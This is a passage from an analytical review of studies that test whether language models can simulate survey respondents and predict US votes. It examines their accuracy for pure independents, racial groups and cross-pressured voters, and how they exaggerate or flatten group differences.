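Argyle and colleagues describe pure independents as the one exception to GPT-3's success, and argue that such conflicted and uninterested voters should be especially hard to predict. There is something to this. If p is the true probability that people with a given profile vote Republican, no forecaster can expect to match more than

average of max(p, 1 − p)

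of their votes. If p is 0.60 for every pure independent, a perfect model agrees with 60% of them. A low score can therefore reflect the voters as well as the model.

Lack of interest in politics can't be the main reason GPT-3 matches fewer pure independents, though. For the 2020 election, its predictions matched the votes of 81% of people with little interest in politics and 77% of moderates. Many people in both groups identify with a party or lean toward one. Pure independents' profiles lack that clue, which is the most useful one for predicting a vote.

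Guessing "Biden" for every pure independent in ICPSR's table would have been right for 63.8% of those who chose a major candidate, well above GPT-3's 53%. But this requires knowing in advance which candidate the group prefers, and surveys disagree. YouGov found that 53% of pure independents voted for Trump in 2020 and 39% for Biden. Excluding third-party votes, Trump's share is 58% in YouGov's figures and 36% in ICPSR's. The ICPSR group has 439 people, so sampling error alone is far too small to explain the difference. A model's predictions for this group can therefore look biased when compared with one survey and accurate when compared with the other.

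For independents, GPT-3's agreement of 0.53 and κ of 0.02 imply a chance agreement of about 0.52. If 63.8% of the group voted for Biden, GPT-3 must have predicted a Biden vote for between 55% and 60% of them. Its predicted Biden share was within ten points of the actual share, but its predictions for individuals were barely better than chance. A campaign that used these predictions to decide which independents to contact would have gained almost nothing.

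The argument that pure independents are hard for anyone to predict also doesn't explain the fall in 2020, since they were presumably conflicted and uninterested in 2016 too, when the correlation was 0.41. With about 440 people, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The 2020 profiles lacked the flag question and the state, and such details may matter more when there is no party to go on. GPT-3's training data also included nothing about the 2020 campaign. But its agreement with real votes held steady or rose for every other party group that year, so the later date alone can't account for the drop.

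### What a fitted statistical model can do

A fairer test is to compare a language model with a statistical model trained on some respondents' votes and applied to others, because the statistical model's accuracy shows how much the profiles reveal about voting. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for the 2017 German election. The profiles covered demographics, religiosity, left-right ideology, party identification and its strength, place of residence, and attitudes to immigration and income inequality. There were eight possible answers, including not voting.

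Holtdirk and colleagues compared language models with three standard methods, logistic regression, random forests and CatBoost (the last two combine many decision trees). When trained on 80% of the respondents, all three methods clearly beat every language model that had seen no survey examples, including GPT-4o. Individual predictions were scored by macro-F1, which gives each party equal weight regardless of size, so a model can't do well by predicting only the large parties. GPT-4o predicted the parties at the extremes too often and non-voters too rarely. Using a language model without survey examples made sense only when less than about 5% of the respondents were available for training.

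A fitted model would probably gain less in the United States, where the party rule already predicts 90% of two-party votes correctly. In ICPSR's table, pure independents cast under 8% of the two-party votes but account for 37% of the rule's expected errors, and weak partisans account for another 29%. These are the voters whose choices a good model could predict better than the party label alone.

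A model trained on survey data does not always predict votes accurately. *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) includes a neural network trained on 80% of a large 2022 survey, the Cooperative Election Study, and tested on the remaining 20%. It predicted vote choice correctly 78% of the time, well below the party rule's accuracy in the 2020 table. Accuracy depends heavily on which traits a model receives, and most of all on whether party is among them, so a fair baseline for GPT-3 has to use the same profile items for the same ANES respondents. Testing such a baseline on pure independents would also settle the argument in the previous section. If a fitted model did no better than guessing the group's majority choice, Argyle and colleagues would be right that the profiles contain little useful information. If it reached 75% accuracy, the profiles would contain information that GPT-3 missed.

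Predicting one answer is also much easier than simulating a whole respondent. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six language models answer 100 questions from the 2024 ANES, using profiles that could include party and ideology. For each real person, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated person. Their score is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the same figure for distances between real people, so it reflects the people the simulation covers worst. A second sample of real people would score about 1.

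The language models scored between 1.28 and 1.37, worse than either baseline. A simple baseline that drew each of a person's answers independently scored 1.25. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that also reproduces how pairs of answers go together, scored 1.09. Both baselines had an advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same respondents they used for scoring. Still, no language model matched the copula in any setting they tried. Party helps more in predicting the vote than in predicting any other answer, and predicting the vote well is little evidence that a model predicts the other 99 answers well.

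### Removing party or ideology

If GPT-3's predictions depend mostly on party, they should get worse without it. In their test on the 2016 election, Argyle and colleagues dropped items from the profile one at a time and also tried profiles with a single item. When they removed both party and ideology, the remaining eight items together predicted the vote better than any one of them did alone. They concluded that GPT-3 combines several pieces of information. Including some items, such as state and political interest, slightly lowered its accuracy.

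Tests that remove a single item are hard to interpret when two items carry much the same information. Abramowitz's *Peak Polarization?* uses decades of ANES data to show that party, ideology and positions on issues have become much more closely connected. If a model can infer "Republican" from "conservative", removing the line that states the voter's party will lower its accuracy only slightly, even if it relies heavily on that line when it is present. A small drop in accuracy therefore can't show that the model ignores party.

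The results of Qi and colleagues show how far ideology can substitute for party in a voter's profile. Their profiles include ideology but not party, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still matched 82% of reported votes in 2012, 83% in 2016 and 85% in 2020. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open-weight model, matched 79%, 82% and 85% with a single run per voter. All of these figures are below the 90% that the party rule, which uses only party, reaches in the 2020 table, even though Claude Sonnet 4.6 is several generations newer than GPT-3. Qi and colleagues also excluded everyone with an incomplete profile, which probably removed some of the hardest people to predict.

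In Germany, Holtdirk and colleagues found that removing party identification worsened every method's predictions, most of all those of language models that had not been trained on the survey. When party is missing, a model fitted to the survey can still learn how ideology, religion and region relate to the vote, while a language model without that training has to rely on associations it picked up from its training text.

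Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Donald Trumps in the Virtual Polls*, went further and gave GPT-4o ANES profiles that included neither party nor ideology. In both 2016 and 2020, the simulated votes produced the wrong winner in eight states, the same number as the respondents' own reported votes. But each profile named the voter's state, so the model could have got most states right by knowing how places like Alabama and Massachusetts usually vote, without predicting individual votes well.

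### Newer models and the party label

Several recent studies examine how much newer models depend on party, although these studies use opinions on issues instead of votes. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with respondents to a large survey of American voters. On every issue analysed, the models relied heavily on party and showed much less sign of using the other traits accurately. Shor and colleagues interpret this as partisan stereotyping. The failure to use the other traits accurately is stronger evidence for that interpretation than the heavy reliance on party, because party is also strongly related to real people's opinions.

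Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, reached a similar result with ten ANES questions and three models (two sizes of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 mini). The profiles affected the spread of answers mainly through party and ideology. They avoided one problem with the earlier removal tests by drawing each trait separately from the survey totals, which made party and ideology unrelated across the simulated people. But this also gave the simulated population far too many liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats.

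Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested eight models against 15 rounds of surveys by the Pew Research Center. Among real people, the opinions of a group defined by two traits were close to the sum of what each trait contributes. In 75% to 82% of the simulated groups, one trait alone explained the answers better than the sum did, and a third trait added almost nothing. This contradicts Argyle and colleagues' view that a model blends many items, at least for opinions. Which trait the models kept was close to arbitrary, apart from a tendency to drop race and religion, so the result doesn't imply that party always dominates. It is hard to reconcile with Shor and colleagues' finding that party dominates on every issue, and vote predictions might follow either pattern.

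More detail in the profile can help predict votes in particular. The survey firm Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, added each voter's turnout history and opinion of Trump's tariffs to the profile, switched to GPT-5 and had the model reason before answering. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, predictions of the 2026 midterm vote improved most, while predictions of Trump's approval rating got worse. Since the firm changed several things at once, the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

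Some profiles omit which party an independent leans toward, the information that matters most for predicting their vote. An example that Verasight published in 2025 describes a 61-year-old woman as a moderate who votes more with "the Independent party". The ANES scale has no such party, and the description does not indicate whether she leans toward the Democrats or the Republicans. In ICPSR's table, 63% of independents who chose Biden or Trump in 2020, including leaners, voted for Biden. A forecaster who knows only that these voters are independents can therefore get 63% of them right by predicting Biden for all of them. A forecaster who also knows which way they lean can get 83% right.

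## Racial groups, and voters whose race and party point different ways

Black Americans vote overwhelmingly Democratic, so race predicts their vote almost as well as party does. When Argyle and colleagues broke down GPT-3's results by race, Black respondents had the highest raw agreement between predicted and actual votes of the three groups in every election, but the lowest Cohen's κ, which corrects for matches expected by chance.

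| Group | Agreement 2012, 2016, 2020 | Tetrachoric correlation | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.82, 0.85, 0.89 | 0.87, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 |
| Black | 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.71, 0.87, 0.81 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.49 |
| Hispanic | 0.86, 0.90, 0.83 | 0.86, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.63, 0.73, 0.63 |

### Guessing "Democrat" for every Black voter

The table doesn't give the share of Black respondents who voted Republican, but agreement and κ together allow an estimate. Call that share s, and suppose GPT-3 predicted Republican votes for the same share of Black respondents. After shuffling, a prediction and a vote would differ with probability 2s(1 − s), so

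2s(1 − s) = (1 − agreement) / (1 − κ).

For 2020, the right-hand side is 0.06 / 0.51 = 0.118, so s is about 6.3%. The same calculation gives about 4.3% for 2016 and 2.2% for 2012.

Of 1,000 Black voters in 2020, about 63 voted for Trump. GPT-3 also predicted 63 Trump votes, but only 33 of those predictions were correct. It missed the other 30 Trump voters and wrongly assigned 30 Biden voters to Trump, which makes 60 errors and an agreement of 0.94. Guessing "Biden" for all 1,000 would have produced 63 errors and also scored 0.94. Guessing the Democrat for everyone would have tied with GPT-3 at 0.96 in 2016 and scored 0.98 against GPT-3's 0.97 in 2012.

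As with the party rule, a model beats the constant guess only if more than half of the exceptions it predicts are correct. By this estimate, GPT-3 correctly identified about a third of Black Republican voters in 2012 and about half in 2016 and 2020. The constant guess has practically the same overall agreement as GPT-3, even though it identifies none of these voters.

GPT-3 therefore wasn't predicting from race alone. If it had been, it would have made the same prediction for every Black respondent, and its κ within that group would have been 0. It may have identified the Republican voters by their party label, their ideology or a combination of items. Argyle and colleagues don't report results by race and party together, so we can't tell which from their figures.

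The estimates are also rough. Argyle and colleagues warn that κ and the tetrachoric correlation work badly when more than 95% of cases are in one cell, such as "voted Democratic, predicted Democratic". By the same calculation, that cell held about 96% of Black respondents in 2012, 94% in 2016 and 91% in 2020, so the 2012 figures are the least reliable.

### Where race and party disagree

A Black Democrat's race and party both suggest a Democratic vote, so a correct prediction doesn't show which one the model used. A Black Republican is a cross-pressured voter, someone whose traits are associated with different parties. For this voter, a model that relies on party should predict a Republican vote, while one that relies on racial stereotypes should predict a Democratic vote.

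Suppose a survey finds the Republican vote shares in the first column of figures below (all invented). Being Black lowers the log-odds of a Republican vote by 1.85 in both parties. The other two columns show a demographic stereotype that doubles this effect and a strict partisan stereotype.

| Voter | Survey | Race weight doubled | Party label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Republican | 95% | 95% | 100% |
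| Black Republican | 75% | 32% | 100% |
| White Democrat | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Black Democrat | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0% |

Doubling the weight on race changes the prediction for Black Democrats by about one point and the prediction for Black Republicans by 43 points, but overall accuracy would barely change. If 5% of these Black voters are Republicans, the model with the doubled weight still matches 95% of Black votes, compared with 97% for a model that reproduces the survey. A model that uses only the party label also matches 97%. A researcher can see that model's mistake only by looking at Black Republicans separately and comparing probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes.

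Ideology and party can also conflict. *General Decision Models* (2026) simulated the 2024 election with about 330,000 voters, using models that return a probability for each candidate without writing an answer. When the voters' profiles contained no social-media posts, liberal Republicans defected to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats did to Trump.

A general lean toward Harris, rather than a stereotype, could explain that ratio. The same run called several states wrongly, all of them won by Trump, which suggests such a lean. If 20% of both groups really defect, a lean that raises an evenly divided voter's chance of choosing Harris from 50% to 61% would raise the predicted defection rate to 28% for liberal Republicans and lower it to 14% for conservative Democrats. Real liberal Republicans may also be less loyal than conservative Democrats. Only a comparison with survey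 respondents could separate these possibilities.

### Do errors follow race or party?

Shor and colleagues report figures for race and party together, but for policy opinions, not votes. Their paper is an unfinished draft, with placeholders for references and an empty conclusion. They had many models predict how about 17,700 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study answered 30 policy questions on subjects such as abortion, guns and immigration.

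To find out which traits the models relied on, the researchers fitted the same regression to the real and the simulated answers. They compared the two sets of regression weights and found that the models relied heavily on party.

They also dealt with the base-rate problem that makes GPT-3's agreement for Black voters so hard to interpret. Their measure, proportionate reduction in error, is

(errors of the majority guess − errors of the model) / errors of the majority guess.

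A score of 0 means the model does no better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Claude 3 Haiku, which tied for the best score across all answers, was right 72% of the time and scored 0.35. This implies that guessing the most common answer was right about 57% of the time, and that the model eliminated roughly a third of the errors from that approach. GPT-3's predictions for Black voters in 2016 and 2020 would score close to 0.

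Shor and colleagues conclude that performance deteriorates substantially for less common groups and name Black Republicans as an example. Their table for GPT-3.5 supports this only in part. For each question, they took the difference between the real and the simulated share of a group that supported the policy. The medians over the 30 questions were:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
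| White | 0.091 (n = 4,652) | 0.141 (n = 3,803) | 0.288 (n = 4,156) |
| Black | 0.155 (n = 1,682) | 0.148 (n = 514) | 0.273 (n = 121) |

Among Republicans, the error follows party more than rarity. The 121 Black Republicans have a slightly smaller error than white Republicans, a group 34 times as large. If rarity were the main problem, their error should be by far the largest. Among white respondents, the error is 0.197 higher for Republicans than for Democrats, and among Black respondents it is 0.118 higher. The error is 0.064 higher for Black Democrats than for white Democrats, but almost the same for Black and white independents.

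GPT-3.5 does worse in another column of the same table. The draft doesn't define the column, but it appears to give the share of questions on which the model correctly predicted the majority's side. That share is 0.83 for white Republicans but only 0.50 for Black Republicans, or 15 questions out of 30. Errors of similar size can produce this difference if Black Republicans are more evenly divided. A 27-point error can't reverse the majority in a group that splits 85 to 15, but it can in a group that splits 55 to 45. GPT-3.5 is therefore poor at predicting which side Black Republicans take, even though its typical error for them is no larger than for other Republicans.

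Every model in the draft's breakdown by party, not only GPT-3.5, had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. For the newer GPT-5 mini, the median error was 0.190 for Republicans and 0.109 for Democrats. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was 0.333 and 0.200.

Two explanations could account for this. A partisan stereotype would make simulated Republicans more conservative than real ones, while a general liberal lean in the models would make them too liberal. The medians in these tables are absolute values, so they don't give the direction of the errors and can't show which explanation is right. The distinction matters for vote predictions because a stereotype would lead models to predict too few Republican defectors, and a liberal lean would lead them to predict too many.

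In the Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested "digital twins", which are simulated versions of individual respondents. The simulated surveys were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

A lean toward one party can't easily explain both of these results. If a model made everyone too liberal, its errors should be largest for conservative groups, not for Black adults, most of whom are Democrats. A better possible explanation is that the model gives too much weight to the party label. If it gives anyone labeled "Democrat" the opinions of a typical white liberal, it will be wrong about Black Democrats whose opinions differ. Shor and colleagues' table shows a larger error for Black Democrats than for white Democrats, which fits this explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

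Republicans aren't the hardest group to predict in every study. In Verasight's 2026 tests, the error was largest for simulated Democrats, at 13.8 points, compared with 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The error for the whole sample was only 6.6 points, so some of the errors must have cancelled out. Which party a model gets most wrong probably depends on both the model and the questions.

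### Groups that look too uniform

A model can get a group's average right and still misrepresent its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) call this the flattening of identity groups. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the models had less diversity within a group than real respondents do. Shor and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that models reduce complex identities to fixed, stereotypical traits.

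In the example of 1,000 Black voters with 63 Trump supporters, a model could get the total exactly right by giving each voter a 6.3% chance of voting for Trump. But that probability would be far too low for Black Republicans and somewhat too high for Black Democrats. Flattening therefore makes predictions least accurate for the people who differ most from the rest of their group.

Cross-pressured voters belong to two groups that vote differently, so it also matters which group the model flattens, or portrays as too uniform. If it flattens Black voters, a Black Republican will look too Democratic, which is a demographic stereotype. If it flattens Republicans, the same person will look too Republican, which is a partisan stereotype. Researchers can tell these errors apart only if they report results for race and party together, rather than just finding that a model "flattens groups".

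*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of Pew's report, finds that synthetic respondents make some answers look nearly universal. Among real people, even very popular positions usually have a minority against them, and a campaign looking for persuadable voters wants to find that minority.

Understating differences within a group is distinct from making groups resemble one another, although some models do both. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that synthetic respondents made groups look more alike than they are. The models kept differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religious affiliation and ethnic origin. This is the opposite of a racial stereotype as defined here, because the models gave ethnicity too little weight.

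In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) gave three leading models personas from different social groups and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics ranging from health and crime to politics. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. Accuracy was also lower for racial and ethnic minorities, among other disadvantaged groups. The baseline is demanding because it uses the real survey average, which the models didn't have, so some of their error may come from misestimating overall public opinion.

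The overall average would be a poor guide to Black voters in presidential elections. In 2020, about 59% of Argyle and colleagues' respondents voted for Biden, compared with an estimated 94% of the Black respondents, a gap of some 35 points. By contrast, Qi and colleagues found that both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B came within one point of the Black vote share in 2020 when the profile included race but not party.

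How Black Americans vote is one of the best-documented facts in American politics, and it probably appears many times in a model's training data. Opinions on health care or policing, broken down by race, are published far less often. Errors on opinion questions are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can predict how a racial group votes. They are more relevant to whether it captures differences within the group, since published election results give less information about those.

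### Hispanic and Asian voters

Hispanic voters are a better test of a model than Black voters because their votes are more divided. Applying the earlier calculation to Argyle and colleagues' figures gives a Republican share of about 25% in 2012 and 2016 and 36% in 2020. Guessing "Democrat" for everyone would then have scored about 0.75, 0.75 and 0.64, while GPT-3 scored 0.86, 0.90 and 0.83. These estimates are less certain than those for Black voters because the assumption of equal shares matters more in a divided group, but GPT-3 still did clearly better in all three elections.

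GPT-3's agreement with Hispanic respondents' votes fell by 7 points between 2016 and 2020, while its agreement with white respondents' votes rose by 4. Hispanic voters moved toward Trump in 2020, after GPT-3's training text ended, so the model may have relied on an outdated pattern. The 2020 profiles also left out the respondent's state, which could matter more for Hispanic voters because the label covers groups with different politics, such as Cuban Americans in Florida and Mexican Americans in California. If GPT-3 relied on party alone, it should have been able to follow much of the change, because the profiles included party in both years.

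When the profile leaves out party, predictions for Hispanic voters as a whole can still be close to the reported result. In 2020, both models that Qi and colleagues tested were within 5 points of the reported Democratic share. But across several elections, the predicted Democratic share was 15 to 22 points too low for Hispanic men and for Hispanic voters with at most a high school education.

| Group | Model and year | Error in Democratic share | Respondents |
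|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic men | Llama, 2012 | −15.4 points | 266 |
| Hispanic men | Claude, 2016 | −17.5 points | 80 |
| Hispanic men | Llama, 2016 | −21.2 points | 80 |
| Hispanic, high school or less | Llama, 2012 | −21.6 points | 208 |
| Hispanic, high school or less | Claude, 2020 | −20.3 points | 74 |
| Hispanic, high school or less | Llama, 2020 | −16.4 points | 73 |

The error for Hispanic men is hidden in the total partly because Claude erred in the opposite direction for Hispanic women. Claude's error for all Hispanic voters in 2016 was at most 7.1 points, and 80 of the 142 Hispanic respondents were men. For the total to be that close, Claude must have overstated the Democratic share among the women by at least 6 points. The errors for men and women therefore differed by at least 23 points, which a researcher who checked only the Hispanic total would have missed.

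Claude's errors for Hispanic voters also changed direction with education. For 2012, it overestimated the Democratic share among those with a bachelor's degree by 14.9 points. The label "Hispanic" alone can't produce errors that change direction with education, so they seem to reflect too much weight on education within the group more than a fixed assumption about Hispanic voters.

Chance and Llama's overall Republican lean explain part of the pattern. Qi and colleagues report the worst subgroup in each comparison, and picking the largest of many noisy errors exaggerates its size. To check this, they shuffled the gender labels within each racial group 1,000 times and measured how large the worst error became by chance. Claude's actual worst error was larger than chance would explain in 2012 and 2016, but not in 2020. Llama leaned Republican overall by about 8 points in 2012 and 5 in 2016.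 That lean accounts for roughly half of its error for Hispanic men in 2012 but less than a quarter in 2016.

There is much less evidence on Asian American voters. Argyle and colleagues have no separate row for them. Qi and colleagues combine them with Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and found that Llama's prediction of this group's Democratic share was 7.8 points too high in 2020. Claude's was 7.1 points too high in 2016, but that error could easily be chance because there were only 42 respondents. The largest racial error in the study, for Native American voters, also comes from a small group.

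Verasight's first test of synthetic polling covered more groups, with questions about Trump's job approval and which party people would support for Congress. Morris put the average error for demographic groups at 8 points in *Synthetic Sampling Report*. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes an error of up to 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump, and larger errors for smaller groups. Futurism reported that even GPT-4o mini, the most accurate model overall, did worse for Black, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents.

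In Verasight's results, rarer groups seem to be predicted less accurately, unlike Black Republicans in Shor and colleagues' results. But estimates from human respondents are noisy for small groups, which makes the measured errors larger even if the model is equally good for everyone. Verasight's groups also differ in party, not just race. A researcher would have to compare Asian and white voters with the same party and ideology to find out whether a model misjudges Asian Americans because of their race.

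## Are differences between groups exaggerated?

A model's 15-point error for a racial group could have many causes besides a stereotype. A stereotype exaggerates the differences between groups, which shows up in the model's answers in three ways. The gap between two groups is wider than in the survey, members of the same group answer too much alike, and a regression on the answers gives some traits weights of the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

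In a two-party vote, arithmetic links wide gaps to missing variety. Let p be the Republican share of all voters and p_g the share in group g. The variance of the vote, which measures how much voters differ, splits into a part within groups and a part between them:

p(1 − p) = average of p_g(1 − p_g) + variance of the group shares p_g.

If two groups of equal size vote 40% and 60% Republican, the variance in individual votes is 0.25, with 0.24 within the groups and 0.01 between them. A model that predicts 20% and 80% gets the same total vote and therefore the same total variance, but 0.16 is within the groups and 0.09 between them. A model that gets the total vote right but makes the groups too uniform must therefore exaggerate the gaps between them. This constraint doesn't apply to opinion scales, because all the answers can cluster near a correct average.

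### Feelings about the parties

The most detailed comparison of group patterns dates from 2023 and used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, so its numbers are now mostly of historical interest. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave the model the profiles of 7,530 people who took part in the ANES in 2016 or 2020. The profiles covered age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. Answering as each person, the model rated 16 groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Thirty runs per profile produced over 3.6 million ratings. The ANES had human ratings for 11 of the groups.

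These ratings measure feelings rather than votes, but they are still relevant because people who feel warmly towards one party and coldly towards the other rarely vote for the one they dislike.

The average simulated ratings were close to the human ones and put the groups in largely the right order. Each average was within a standard deviation of the human average, though this is a loose standard because people's ratings vary so widely. The errors were larger when Bisbee and colleagues divided the respondents by race and party. Ratings of the parties, liberals and conservatives were then often 10 to 20 points too extreme. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats do. Simulated Republicans, especially Black Republicans, also gave ratings that were too extreme.

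The result for Black Republicans points towards a partisan stereotype, because putting too much weight on race would have made their predicted feelings about the two parties milder.

To show how such data would affect a research project, Bisbee and colleagues measured how much more warmly partisans rate their own party than the other one. The difference was 47.4 points in the 2012 ANES. They then calculated how many people a researcher would have to interview to detect the increase since 2012.

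| | ANES, 2016 and 2020 | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in warmth | 55.2 | 59.9 |
| Standard deviation | 31.4 | 16.1 |
| Interviews needed for an 80% chance of detecting the increase | 129 | 16 |

The average gap between partisans' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party is only 9% larger in ChatGPT's simulations than among real people, but its spread is about half as large. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 4% of real partisans would feel warmer towards the other party, compared with roughly one in 10,000 simulated partisans. Those 4% are the people most likely to vote for the other party, so a model can nearly match the average partisan and still leave out almost all of them.

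### Weights of the wrong size or sign

Bisbee and colleagues also ran 22 regressions, one for each of the 11 groups in each year. Each regression combined the human and simulated ratings and estimated how much the weight of every trait differed between them:

rating = α + γI + β·x + λ·(I·x) + error.

Here x stands for the traits in the profile, and I is 1 for a ChatGPT rating and 0 for a human one. β is each trait's weight in the human data, and λ is how much ChatGPT's weight differs from β. A model that reproduced the structure of the survey data would have a λ near zero for every trait.

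λ differed significantly from zero for 48% of the weights. In 32% of those cases, the weight also had the opposite sign from the human one, which works out to about 15% of all weights. With thousands of respondents even a small difference can be significant, so the 48% indicates how often the weights were wrong but not by how much.

The model's weights for ideology were closest to the human ones, and its weights for party tended to be too large. Its weights for demographic traits were much less accurate and sometimes had the wrong sign. A wrong sign is hard to reconcile with the "kernel of truth" account of stereotypes, in which people exaggerate a real difference. It suggests that the model had not learned how these traits relate to feelings among people with the same party and ideology.

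A second test by Bisbee and colleagues supports this. When they removed all the demographic traits from the profile and kept only the political ones, the average error barely changed. When they removed the political traits instead, the errors grew sharply for the parties, liberals and conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims. ChatGPT's accuracy on politically charged groups therefore came almost entirely from the political traits.

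The prompt's wording also affected the exaggeration. A version that began "I am a" produced less polarised ratings than the main prompt, which began "You are a", but its errors were larger overall. People also exaggerate polarisation when they estimate other people's attitudes, so the "You are a" prompt may have led the model to describe a type of person as an outsider would.

Even an unchanged prompt gave different results over time. Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. On average,

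July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating.

By this formula, a gap of 40 points between two groups in April would shrink to 30 in July. The slope was 0.93 in June, before the update, so random variation between runs explains only part of the change. An estimate of exaggeration therefore applies only to the model version and prompt used to make it.

### Gaps in the predicted vote

In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o vote in the 2020 election on behalf of artificial voters in 21 states. They built these voters mainly from census data. Each profile gave age, gender, ethnicity, family, education, occupation, income and place of residence, but not party or ideology.

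The researchers tried three prompts. The direct prompt gave only the profile and the year. A second also included the parties' policies and the candidates' biographies. The multi-step prompt first had GPT-4o place the voter on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, then added that guess to the profile and asked for the vote.

| Prompt | Average error in the Republican share |
|---|---|
| Direct | −22.8 points |
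| With policies and biographies | −15.0 points |
| Multi-step | +0.3 points |

The multi-step prompt almost eliminated the overall error, but gaps between groups remained far too wide. Simulated men preferred the Republican by 47.6 points, compared with 2 points among real men in a Pew study of the 2020 electorate. Yu and colleagues found similar exaggeration by race, age and education, although the multi-step prompt came closer to the real pattern than the direct prompt did.

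The 47.6-point lead is consistent only with the multi-step prompt. Trump won about 47% of the two-party vote in these states, weighted by electoral votes, so the direct prompt gave him about 24%. If half of the voters are men, he could have won at most 48% of men under that prompt, even if no women voted for him. The multi-step prompt probably came closer to how the real groups voted largely because it removed the lean towards the Democrats, rather than because it narrowed the gaps.

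The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the gender gap. With a Republican share of 47% overall and 74% among men, the share among women would be about 20%, a gap of 54 points. The real shares would be about 51% for men and 43% for women, a gap of 8 points. By this estimate, gap amplification is close to 7, and the errors for men and women almost completely cancel in the total.

GPT-4o had to infer each voter's politics from demographic traits, so the result fits the guessed-party explanation, except that the model guessed ideology instead of party. The first step of the prompt turns a probable ideology into a definite one, and the second step can't restore the uncertainty. A model given each person's real party might show a much smaller gender gap.

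### Ideology as a near-perfect predictor

Yu and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression that predicted the vote from ideology alone, measured on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. They took ideology from the language model's predictions for the simulated voters and from respondents' answers for the ANES.

| | Weight of ideology | Pseudo R² | Republican vote one step to the right of an even split |
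|---|---|---|---|
| ANES respondents | 1.53 | 0.44 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 election | 4.95 | 0.75 | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o, 2020 election | 7.76 | 0.91 | 99.96% |

Pseudo R² measures how well ideology accounts for the votes and would be 1 if ideology predicted every vote. The last column is calculated from the weights. The log-odds are 0 at the point on the scale where voters split evenly, so they equal the weight one step to the right of that point.

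In the 2024 simulation, pseudo R² approached 1 with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 72B and DeepSeek-V3. A single point on the scale separated all the simulated Democratic voters from all the simulated Republican voters, which statisticians call complete separation. The regression then has no finite best weight, because a larger weight always fits slightly better.

Part of the contrast with the ANES comes from the method. The model first chose an ideology and then saw that choice in the prompt for the vote, which makes its vote agree with its ideology. People answer the ideology question with some error, and many only loosely understand the labels.

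A trait can also have a large weight in a logistic regression because votes are less random, even if the trait doesn't matter too much relative to others. We can model a vote as a score that adds up the effects of the traits and a random part of size σ, with a Republican vote whenever the score is above zero. The regression can only estimate each effect divided by σ, so halving σ doubles the weight of every trait without changing their relative importance.

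This complicates the test for a demographic stereotype. If a model gives race twice the survey's weight, it may rely too heavily on race or leave out the randomness in real votes. The ratio of race's weight to party's weight helps separate these possibilities. If only the randomness is missing, the ratio matches the survey's, while a demographic stereotype raises it. The regression by Yu and colleagues has ideology as its only predictor, so it can't show which explanation is right. Missing randomness doesn't distort the weights in the thermometer regressions this way, so the excessive weight on party there is better evidence of a partisan stereotype.

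### Wider gaps on some questions, narrower on others

A model given only a short profile may fill in the rest from group averages, so more detail about each person might reduce the exaggeration. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes this as part of the appeal of digital twins, which combine a language model with detailed information about one person.

The Pew Research Center's test in September 2026 offers little support for that hope. Smith and colleagues compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls and found that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees survey methods at Pew, described the wider research similarly and added that AI estimates capture Republican views less well than Democratic ones.

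However, across the ten American and Canadian surveys that Ratto examined, models widened the gaps between groups on some topics and narrowed them on others. For example, they nearly erased group differences in access to services. Stereotyping that always exaggerates real differences can't explain both results.

Overconfidence could explain both. Suppose a model knows the correct share for each group but favours the more likely answer too strongly, multiplying the group's log-odds by k. This sharpening moves every group away from 50%, whereas a stereotype widens the gap between groups. The table compares sharpening at k = 3 with the stereotype formula at θ = 1, which also triples the gap in log-odds.

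| True shares in two groups | After sharpening | With a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 35% and 65% | 35% and 65% |
| 60% and 90% | 77% and 99.9% | 20% and 98% |

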